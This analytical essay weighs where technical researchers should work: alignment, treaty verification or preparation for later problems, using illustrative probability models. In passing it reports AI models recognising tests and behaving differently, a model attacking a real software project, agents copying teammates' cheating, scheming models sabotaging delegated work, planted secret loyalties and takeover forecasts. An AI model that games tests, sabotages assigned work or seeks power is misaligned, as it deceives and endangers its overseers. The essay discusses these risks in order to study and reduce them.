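Comparative advantage determines who should do each task, but not how much of each is needed. Suppose a field has 30 such researchers and five such specialists, and each kind of work is useless without the other, so the benefit is units of alignment multiplied by units of coordination. If all the researchers do alignment and all the specialists do coordination, the field produces 300 units of alignment and 25 of coordination, for a benefit of 7,500. If 13 researchers switch to coordination, it produces 170 units of alignment and 103 of coordination, and the benefit rises to its maximum of 17,510. Those 13 should switch even though their comparative advantage is in alignment, because there are too few specialists.

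With 25 specialists, which roughly matches the ratio of non-technical to technical staff in the 2025 counts, only five researchers should switch. If the benefit were the sum of the two kinds of work, none should switch. Anyone who argues that every technical researcher should work on alignment therefore also needs a claim about how much coordination the world already has, and that claim doesn't follow from comparative advantage.

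### Technical work on other risks

The example also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the researcher's only alternative to alignment is a job that suits someone else, whereas much of the work on other risks is technical too.

Verifying a treaty is a good example. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check whether AI companies have slowed down. Each company would log everything its chips do, including the hours used, the type of chip and the model involved, and publish the share of computing use that went into making AI more capable. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%.

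A company that has promised to slow down has a reason to cheat, perhaps by labelling a training run as work for customers. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic logs would be reliable under those conditions, but they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Somebody also has to decide how to add up hours on very different chips and how to distinguish capability research from other research. Diplomats can't do this work without help from people who know how companies train models.

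Technical researchers can use the same skills in jobs outside alignment, such as planting secret loyalties in models and trying to detect them, running thousands of agents together to see whether cheating spreads, or writing software that a computer can prove free of certain flaws. If the researcher in the example could produce 9 units of treaty verification a year instead of 6 units of general coordination work, they should switch from alignment once a unit of treaty verification was worth more than 1.11 units of alignment.

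Technical researchers don't always have to choose between alignment and other AI risks. For example, better tools for exposing a model's hidden goals reduce the risks of both misalignment and coups.

Christiano has defended something close to the claim that technical researchers should work on alignment. In a 2020 overview of research areas, Critch recommended computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Christiano replied that he would rather see people improve institutions directly, or make AI relatively better at tasks that help to guide society. But he didn't think computer scientists were the best people for either job.

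Critch argues, in effect, that technical research changes what governments can demand. A company can more easily call a demand impossible when meeting it would take ten years of research than when it would take one. Researchers who expect a demand can therefore make it politically realistic by starting on the solution early.

One commenter on the overview, who had worked for a medical equipment company, thought this exaggerated the need for new techniques. Regulators already make such companies document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if the records aren't good enough. Regulators could do the same with AI companies without any technical innovation. The commenter seems right about ordinary regulation, where an inspector can demand more documents. But better paperwork probably won't be enough between rival countries that expect each other to cheat.

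### Would companies do alignment anyway?

Even if technical researchers are best at alignment, they may not be needed there. In his overview, Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they would help humanity survive AI and for how neglected they were. He called the scores entirely subjective. The scores for six of the areas are below.

| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
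|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | How AI can learn what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness | How AI can stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | How AI systems learn while interacting | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice | How to combine many people's preferences | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | What goes on inside a model | 8 | 6 | 2 |
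| Accountability | How to hold AI systems and their makers to account | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning and robustness are central to single-model alignment, and Critch ranked them last because companies would pay for them. A company has to know what its customers want before it can sell to them, and it can't release a product that fails whenever conditions change. He also thought this research would mostly lead companies to release products sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties.

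Interpretability, which usually means studying one model at a time, shares the top score, so the ranking doesn't simply penalize work on single models. Multi-agent reinforcement learning scored nearly as low as preference learning, because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. By his standards, a researcher who left alignment for just any multi-agent project would have gained very little.

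The argument continued in 2021 in the comments on Critch's stories about automated companies. Critch said he would reconsider if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies wanted, but he didn't expect them to stop. Christiano agreed that companies would eventually try hard, but still saw reasons to start early. He thought so few people worked on alignment then that each newcomer made a large proportional difference. Fields are also hard to expand quickly, so the first researchers make later investment more productive by training others and working out which questions to ask. If AI advanced fast, companies that had waited would have little time to learn.

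The value of an early start depends on whether people can divide the work, as a participant in a separate debate pointed out. Suppose companies will eventually put 1,000 people on a problem. If all of them can work in parallel, ten researchers who start two years early contribute 20 person-years and save the companies about a week. If the problem is a series of steps that each take a year no matter how many people work on them, the early researchers could save two years. Christiano's case is much stronger for ideas that build on one another than for testing that a large team can divide.

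He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on starting early. Companies may be satisfied with a misaligned system if it seems to do a good job, keeps the board happy and passes the best audits that people can understand. Commercial pressure would then lead them to fix only the faults that customers notice. This is the more serious objection to Critch, because companies could spend a great deal on alignment and still do too little of the kind that matters most.

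Critch's position was narrower than his scores suggest. He didn't want Paul Christiano or other alignment researchers to change fields. He thought "another Paul" would do more good by working on problems involving several AI systems and several principals, because those problems affect what people want their AI to do in the first place. Critics replied that he had described alignment research as generally unhelpful, which is a stronger claim.

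Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the debate for his newsletter, guessed that alignment was the better choice for technical research at the margin, other things being equal. But he thought the researcher's own interest in the topic mattered more, and Critch agreed enthusiastically. In the example, a researcher who did twice as much coordination work because they cared about it would produce 12 units instead of 6, and should choose coordination even if a unit of it was worth the same as a unit of alignment work.

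Shah also accepted much of what Critch said about incentives. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from badly aligned AI at only 10% if nobody intervened for the sake of the long-term future, largely because companies had strong reasons to prevent it. He disagreed with Critch mainly because he was much more optimistic about governance, and the two recommended different careers despite largely agreeing about what companies would pay for.

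### What companies have paid for since

All this is more than five years old, and companies have spent a lot of money since. RLHF, a form of preference learning, became a standard way to train chatbots, much as you would expect from Critch's argument.

About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic counted research that served safety and capability equally as capability research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, adds that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so its share of computing is a poor measure of its share of effort.

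Six per cent could still be a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that goes on serving customers. If a quarter went to research, a hypothetical share, six per cent of that would give safety research about $600 million of computing a year at the third-quarter rate. Researchers outside the company can't add much to work on that scale by repeating its experiments, so they would do better to look for questions it isn't studying.

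Critch was therefore right that at least one company would pay for this kind of work. But Anthropic, which has built its brand around safety, used nearly 16 times as much research computing on everything else. That gives some support to Christiano's worry that companies won't do enough. Companies also find models useful before they are well aligned. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to selected defenders even though the model attacked a real software project in the UK test. This suggests that a company will sometimes stop short of the alignment that outsiders would want. It isn't quite what Christiano predicted, because Anthropic knows about the faults and hasn't been fooled by a good performance.

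Critch's test also applies to the other technical jobs. Companies have commercial reasons to secure their software, and companies that sell teams of agents need those teams to work. They have much less reason to prove to a foreign government that they have slowed down, or to help outsiders find out whether their chief executive has planted a secret loyalty in a model. If neglect is the deciding factor, treaty verification and independent auditing look like better choices than alignment or most research on groups of agents.

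Demand for such work may be growing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to its own risk assessment teams'. Those organisations will need people who can tell when a company's measurements are misleading, and good alignment researchers are obvious candidates.

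### How much of the research does AI do?

These comparisons assume that people do the research, which is less and less true. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90%, but wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured. On the scale Anthropic used, which comes from Epoch AI, the level just below full autonomy means that AI does most of a task from a broad instruction and people only supervise.

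To get the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude judged how automated that work was. Anthropic was relying on its own model to grade that model's contribution, so the grades may be generous and the 26% is only a rough figure.

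Outside evidence points the same way but is also uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

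People also dispute how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it was less than half, where METR had put it at about 80%. His argument starts from the fact that research needs both labour and computing power, since an idea is no use until somebody has tested it. In one model he uses, progress is proportional to

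(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

In the formula for progress in AI software, doubling both labour and computing doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46-fold. If the formula holds even roughly for safety research, AI labour alone won't be enough there either. Ten times as much labour would speed up safety research about 3.5 times if its computing budget stayed the same, and ten times if the budget grew to match. Safety teams may then be short of computing power rather than researchers, and the company's leaders decide how much computing power they get.

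### Is capability research easier to automate?

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research. Capability researchers can train and test AI against clear scores. On one widely used coding test, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Nobody has a similar score for whether a model is honest or would let people correct it.

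A model can also spoil a test of its alignment by recognising that it is being tested. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of test transcripts, but tools that read its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed those signals, the model misbehaved modestly more often. An automated researcher that worked to raise the model's alignment score might therefore teach it to spot tests. Spotting a test would not let a model fake a solution to a hard mathematics problem.

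Lermen adds that alignment raises conceptual questions that capability research can mostly ignore, such as what an AI should do when two of its principals give conflicting instructions. Researchers can't avoid the problem by building an automated overseer, because the overseer would itself have to be well aligned.

Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he observes that the difficulty of judging research will also slow the automation of other sciences and, to some extent, capability research, so companies will spend heavily on solving it. But the solution could arrive too late, after AI has made rapid progress on capabilities. He also expects a shortage of training data, because alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts who can grade new attempts.

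The first figures on AI-run research don't show it neglecting safety. In the week that Anthropic measured, safety took 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out, twice its share of research overall. Anthropic has also run thousands of agents in parallel on the open alignment problem of how to get a strong model to learn well from a weaker supervisor. Lermen's argument could still be right, because the agents may be working on the parts of safety where results can be scored. A large volume of automated alignment research wouldn't show that anyone was making progress on the other parts.

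### Where people are still scarce

If AI does more of the coding and runs more of the experiments, researchers who are mainly good at those tasks lose much of their advantage. Suppose an AI agent can produce either 100 units of experiments or 2 units of good judgement about what to study in a year, and a researcher can produce either 10 or 4. The agent gives up 50 units of experiments for each unit of judgement, while the researcher gives up only 2.5. The researcher should therefore leave the experiments to the agent, at least while there isn't enough computing power to run agents for everything.

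In June 2026, people still had better judgement than AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress to a career, in which employees start with tasks someone else specified and end up deciding which problems are worth working on. Anthropic cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose the most important problems, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*.

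Models were already getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic showed its models real research sessions at difficult points, and the newest one chose a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test favoured the models, because Anthropic picked moments just before the researcher took a wrong turn. Even so, choosing the next experiment may no longer be a human job by the time somebody who starts a three-year doctorate now finishes it.

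Checking the work will probably need people for longer, and there are far too few of them to read it all. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one part in 10,000. Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. People who can design good summaries, decide what to sample and notice flaws in plausible safety arguments would be more useful than people who can produce more research.

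If capability research is easier to automate, human effort becomes more valuable in the parts of alignment where no score measures progress. That supports the defender's conclusion, but for a somewhat different group of people. A philosopher or a mathematician may be better than a machine learning engineer at defining what it means for an AI to accept correction. Machine learning experts would still be needed to grade attempts and write the examples that Carlsmith expects to be in short supply. He thinks researchers should aim first for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, because that can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence and would greatly speed up the rest of the work.

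The same imbalance makes a slowdown more valuable, since alignment research would need the extra time to catch up. That makes treaty verification more valuable too, and automation may not relieve the shortage of people working on it. AI can help design the logs and look for loopholes, but two rival governments still have to believe the result. If neither will let the other's AI inspect its data centres, they will need human inspectors who understand the technology and whom both sides trust.

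## Which estimates and observations would change the ranking?

The choice between alignment, treaty verification and other work depends on what people are good at and how much success in each area would help. Nobody knows the probabilities involved, but a small mathematical model can still show which of them matter most. The model below is an illustration with invented starting numbers, and none of the researchers in this debate uses it.

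### Four chances

In the model, the future goes well if three things happen in turn. The world gets through the period before aligned AI can help, developers succeed at alignment, and people or AI systems then handle the problems that remain. The chance of a good outcome is

*P* = *s* × *a* × *h*,

where *s* is the chance of getting through the early period, *a* is the chance that alignment succeeds, and *h* is the chance that the later problems turn out all right. Preparation made now handles those problems with chance *e*. If it doesn't, aligned AI handles what preparation missed with chance *d*. The later problems ruin things only if both fail, so

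*h* = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *d*).

This is a special case of the earlier formula *ab* + (1 − *a*)*c*. It splits *b* into *s* and *h*, and it sets *c* to 0, which assumes that nothing goes well without aligned AI. That assumption favors the view that alignment should come first.

Suppose *s* is 0.9, *a* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.3. Someone who trusts aligned AI to fix nearly everything might set *d* at 0.9, while someone who expects governments to ignore its advice, or a few owners to keep the AI for themselves, might choose 0.4. The table shows how many percentage points *P* gains when one quantity rises by one percentage point.

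| | If *d* = 0.9 | If *d* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome, *P* | 50% | 31% |
| Gain from a point of *a* (alignment) | 0.837 | 0.522 |
| Gain from a point of *s* (early period) | 0.558 | 0.348 |
| Gain from a point of *d* (help from aligned AI) | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Gain from a point of *e* (preparation) | 0.054 | 0.324 |

If *d* is 0.9, a one-point gain in alignment (*a*) is worth 15.5 times as much as a one-point gain in preparation (*e*), because aligned AI would fix most of what preparation fixes. If *d* is 0.4, it is worth only 1.6 times as much. If *d* is below about 0.23, the gain in preparation is worth more.

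A point of *a* is worth 1.5 times as much as a point of *s* in both cases. This ratio is *s*/*a*, or 0.9/0.6, so it doesn't depend on *d*. Alignment ranks higher because *a* is the lower of the two factors. If someone thought the early period was more dangerous, and put *s* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.9, *s* would have the same advantage instead.

### From points to work

To choose between jobs, people have to multiply these ratios by how far a unit of work moves each quantity. Suppose a team could spend a year either on alignment, raising *a* by a hundredth of a point, or on preparation, raising *e* by a twentieth of a point. If *d* is 0.9, the team does 3.1 times more good by working on alignment. If *d* is 0.4, it does 3.1 times more good by working on preparation. Two people who disagree only about *d* could therefore recommend opposite careers.

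Work other than alignment research also raises *a*. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that developing AI safely depends on progress on safety, the ability to judge how risky a development is, and the ability to hold capabilities back when necessary. A diplomat who secures two more years for alignment research may raise *a* more than most of the researchers do.

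Experts disagree about how much time would be enough. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, even with AI helping on safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects that gaining the time would require an international agreement.

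In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains that his group's modelling also suggests short waits would gain little time. Amodei's waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has agreed to try would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days. These are medians of wide ranges, but if Lifland is right that alignment needs years, none of the measures would raise *a* by much.

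Seth Herd and the writer cousin_it compared alignment with slowing AI down in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026). They revised their statements in response to each other until neither wanted to make further changes, and their views ended up much closer. In the model, their question is mostly about which kind of work raises *a* more for the same effort. It has little to do with *d*, so people who agreed on the answer could still disagree about whether to prepare for the problems that come after alignment.

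### Where the model could mislead

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that multiplying risk factors together can hide important differences between the ways things go wrong. The causes can also interact. For example, competition may weaken safeguards, and a catastrophe may speed up the loss of human influence.

Multiplying *s*, *a* and *h* is valid if each is the chance of success *given* that the earlier steps went well. The formula for *h* is more doubtful, because it treats preparation and aligned AI as two separate attempts at the same problems. Much of the preparation that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend is meant to help governments use AI well, so it should raise *d* too. If raising *e* by one point also raised *d* by half a point, alignment's advantage over preparation would shrink from 15.5 times to 3.4 times when *d* is 0.9, and would almost disappear when *d* is 0.4.

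The ranking also depends on setting *c* to 0. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, expects poorly controlled AI to do large-scale harm but doubts that it would overthrow governments by military force. If he is right, the world might recover from a failure of alignment. Suppose *c* is 0.2, meaning that the world has a 20% chance of doing well after such a failure if it gets through the early period. With *d* at 0.4, a point of *a* then adds 0.34 points to the overall chance, about the same as a point of *e* (0.32) and less than a point of *s* (0.43). With *d* at 0.9, a point of *a* still adds 12 times as much as a point of *e*. Doubts about takeover therefore lower alignment's ranking most for people who already doubt that aligned AI would solve the other problems.

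### If alignment makes the early period more dangerous

More obedient AI could help people seize power before anyone has an aligned superintelligence, so *s* might fall as *a* rises. Progress on alignment then lowers *P* only if *s* falls by more than 1.5 points (*s*/*a*) for each point that *a* rises.

For example, if *a* rises from 60% to 61% and *s* falls from 90% to 89%, the chance of both surviving the early period and succeeding at alignment rises from 54% to 54.3%. If *s* falls to 88% instead, that chance drops to 53.7%.

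Alignment research would have to help plotters a great deal for that harm to outweigh the benefit of a large rise in *a*. If *a* rose from 60% to 80%, *s* would have to fall from 90% to below 67.5% before the progress did harm overall. The chance of an early disaster would then have more than tripled, from 10% to over 32.5%.

A power grab could also come later, when a dictator with an aligned superintelligence refuses to let it solve anybody else's problems. This would lower *d* instead of *s*. Alignment would then do harm only if each one-point increase in *a* lowered *d* by more than 2.2 points when *d* is 0.9, or by more than 1.4 points when *d* is 0.4.

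### What published estimates measure

Researchers have published many probabilities of disaster, but the events and conditions differ so much that nobody can simply enter them in the model.

In the 2021 argument over automated companies, Critch gave at least a 10% chance to a race to the bottom this century, in which two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their AI and its safety until humanity went extinct against its will. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a single power or system taking over the world. He said he would bet at those odds, and that both estimates had fallen significantly in about three years, as computer scientists became more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments put pressure on technology companies.

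Some of Critch's 10% belongs to *a*, so his figures don't show that coordination matters three times as much as alignment. Shulman replied to Critch that a "robot rebellion" could easily involve software from more than one company or country. One competitor might release rogue AI that outcompetes everyone else's because its makers skipped the work of aligning it. Such a disaster could fall under the 10%, yet better alignment would prevent it. Critch and Shulman disagreed about how much of the 10% belongs to *a*.

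Carlsmith made a narrower estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He multiplied his credences in a chain of premises and got about 5% for an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI that seeks power. He left out catastrophes from other kinds of misalignment and cases where AI gives power to the wrong people. Because the figure covers only one way alignment can fail, it can't be used to compare alignment with other risks.

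Two more recent estimates are similar but rest on nearly opposite assumptions. Greenblatt's 7% for the risk from misalignment assumes that the world makes a great effort. He thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI in January 2026, from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming *no* further progress on alignment. If Dalrymple is right, most of the danger has already gone. Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" covers more than either estimate, since it isn't limited to extinction or to misalignment.

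Christiano gives the most alarming estimates. He opened his Hinton Lectures in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them, even a president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow it down, but expects the risk to remain exceptionally high even then. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying in September, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

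Christiano gave shorter-term figures in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without slowing down for precautions. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

The even chance of takeover means that *a* can be at most 0.5 if development goes at full speed, since a takeover requires alignment to have failed. The one-year figures also suggest an upper limit on *a*. If only a superintelligence could take over, dividing a takeover risk above 10% by a one in three chance of superintelligence gives a risk above 30% once superintelligence exists. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope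 is that AI systems will find the solution along the way.

The more pessimistic an estimate of *a* is, the more each added point of *a* is worth. If *a* is 0.4, a point of *a* is worth 2.25 times as much as a point of *s*, and 2.4 times as much as a point of *e* even when *d* is only 0.4. If *a* is 0.93, roughly what Greenblatt's 7% would give after a great effort, a point of *a* is worth about the same as a point of *s* or *e*. But pessimists may also think alignment is so hard that a year of work barely raises *a*. Christiano and Lifland both want a pause, which makes sense if they think time raises *a* more reliably than extra researchers do.

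None of these estimates is for *d*, although the choice between alignment and preparation depends heavily on it. The closest is the guess in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people are relatively unlikely to *all* lose power once alignment is solved. That guess doesn't justify setting *d* at 0.9, because it leaves out cases where aligned AI serves only a few people.

### Observations that would move the numbers

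Because *d* is so uncertain, evidence about it would be more useful than another takeover forecast. The table lists observations that would strengthen or weaken the case for putting alignment first, some of which researchers could make now.

| Observation | What it would move | Supports alignment first if | Counts against it if | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive work by more and less aligned models of equal ability | *s*, and the chance of coping without alignment | the more aligned model defends much better | checks and restrictions make both equally useful | Now |
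| Governments' response to AI advice against their interests | *d* | they follow it | they ignore it | Small trials now |
| Behaviour of groups of individually aligned models | *s* and *d* | groups become safe as their members improve | groups stay less safe than their members | Now |
| A catastrophe caused by obedient AI | *s* or *d* | years of heavy use pass without one | one happens | Only by waiting |
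| Sabotage of delegated defensive work | *a* | AI sabotages real work | thorough audits find none | Tests now, real cases by waiting |
| Whether companies keep early safety promises | how far work can move *e* | they break them | they keep them | From January 2027 |

The first observation would test the delegation argument directly. Researchers could train two versions of one model and leave one with a known fault, such as hiding its failures. They would have to confirm that both are equally good at ordinary security tasks, because a model that refuses more requests can look less able than it is. Each version would then repair programs with planted flaws, and reviewers who didn't know which version did the work would count the flaws it missed or added.

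Such a trial could be fairly small. If one version left exploitable flaws in 5% of programs and the other in 10%, researchers would need about 430 programs per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could then repeat the trial with a second model checking every repair. If the checks eliminated the difference, defenders would have less reason to wait for better alignment. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) didn't test defensive work, but it varied the strength of alignment in groups of agents working in 16 languages and found that the effect of safety measures could reverse from one language to another.

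A trial like this can measure unintentional errors and bad habits, but a scheming model might repair all 430 programs perfectly and wait to sabotage a more important task.

Evidence on governments would do the most to settle *d*. The warnings Shulman expects leaders to heed serve the leaders' own interests. Yet he thought that the United States and China, even with aligned advisers on both sides, might knowingly take enormous risks and wreck the world, though they probably wouldn't. To prevent extreme power concentration, leaders would have to follow advice that reduces their own power.

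Researchers could start with a much smaller test, giving officials equally well-argued recommendations from one AI system and randomly varying whether each would help or hurt the official's own department. If officials accepted 60% of the recommendations that helped their department and 15% of those that hurt it, anyone who had estimated *d* from the first kind would have to lower it a great deal for problems that governments themselves cause. But a department's budget is a much smaller stake than a presidency, so better evidence would be a government that let courts inspect its military AI because its own AI adviser recommended it, without an election or scandal forcing it to.

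Groups of models are easier to study, and most of the evidence so far counts against ranking alignment first. Vaid's agents, for instance, cheated far more once they had seen a teammate get away with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) describes another failure, in which agents in teams tend to stay within their assigned tasks even when they see harm they would have stepped in to prevent if working alone. Each agent is following its instructions, and an agent that took on whatever it liked could be dangerous too.

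If obedience is part of the cause, making each agent more obedient won't remove the problem. Training agents to report harm outside their own task might, and a defender could fairly call that progress on single-model alignment. To find out, researchers would need to test several generations of models, alone and in teams, on many tasks. One good result wouldn't be enough, because *Aligning AI Teams* warns that a small gap on one task doesn't show that a team is safe on others, and Shen and colleagues' results also varied by task.

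People can decide in advance what they would conclude from an AI catastrophe. Suppose one camp thinks that obedient AI will cause 20% of AI catastrophes and another thinks it will cause 70%. Someone who considered the two views equally likely should become 78% confident in the second view after one catastrophe caused by obedient AI, and 92% confident after two.

The first catastrophes may not be representative of later ones, though. A terrorist can do great damage with an obedient model of moderate ability, while a rogue AI can't seize power until it is far more capable. Obedient AI could therefore cause all the early disasters even if misalignment caused the worst one later. An early disaster should lower *s* a lot but barely change *a*. For the same reason, a few years without one would only modestly support putting alignment first.

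Sabotage would be the clearest evidence on the other side. The 2026 UK test showed that a model can do serious harm while pursuing the goal it was given, but its task was to attack a network, not to defend one. If engineers found that an AI assigned to secure real software had knowingly left a way in, that would be an example of what the delegation argument predicts. They would still need to rule out honest error, for instance by checking whether the model had correctly described the flaw in its private reasoning but left it out of its report.

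Finding no sabotage is harder to interpret. If auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen repairs, and would catch any sabotage in them but find none, they can be about 95% confident that the model sabotages fewer than one repair in 1,000. But this result covers only the kinds of job they sampled. If the model sabotages only when it could gain a lot, auditors need to check the most sensitive jobs, and there may be only a few dozen of those. If they check 30 and find no sabotage, they can rule out only rates above about 10% with the same confidence.

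Evidence on preparation will arrive soonest. The six AI companies in the White House's voluntary safety accord face their first deadlines in December and January. If they meet the deadlines, and their outside auditors find faults that the companies then fix, that would suggest early work on governance can move *e* within a few months. If they miss the deadlines and face no consequences, a year spent negotiating another voluntary promise is probably worth less than it looked, and the people who would have negotiated it have more reason to work on alignment or binding law.
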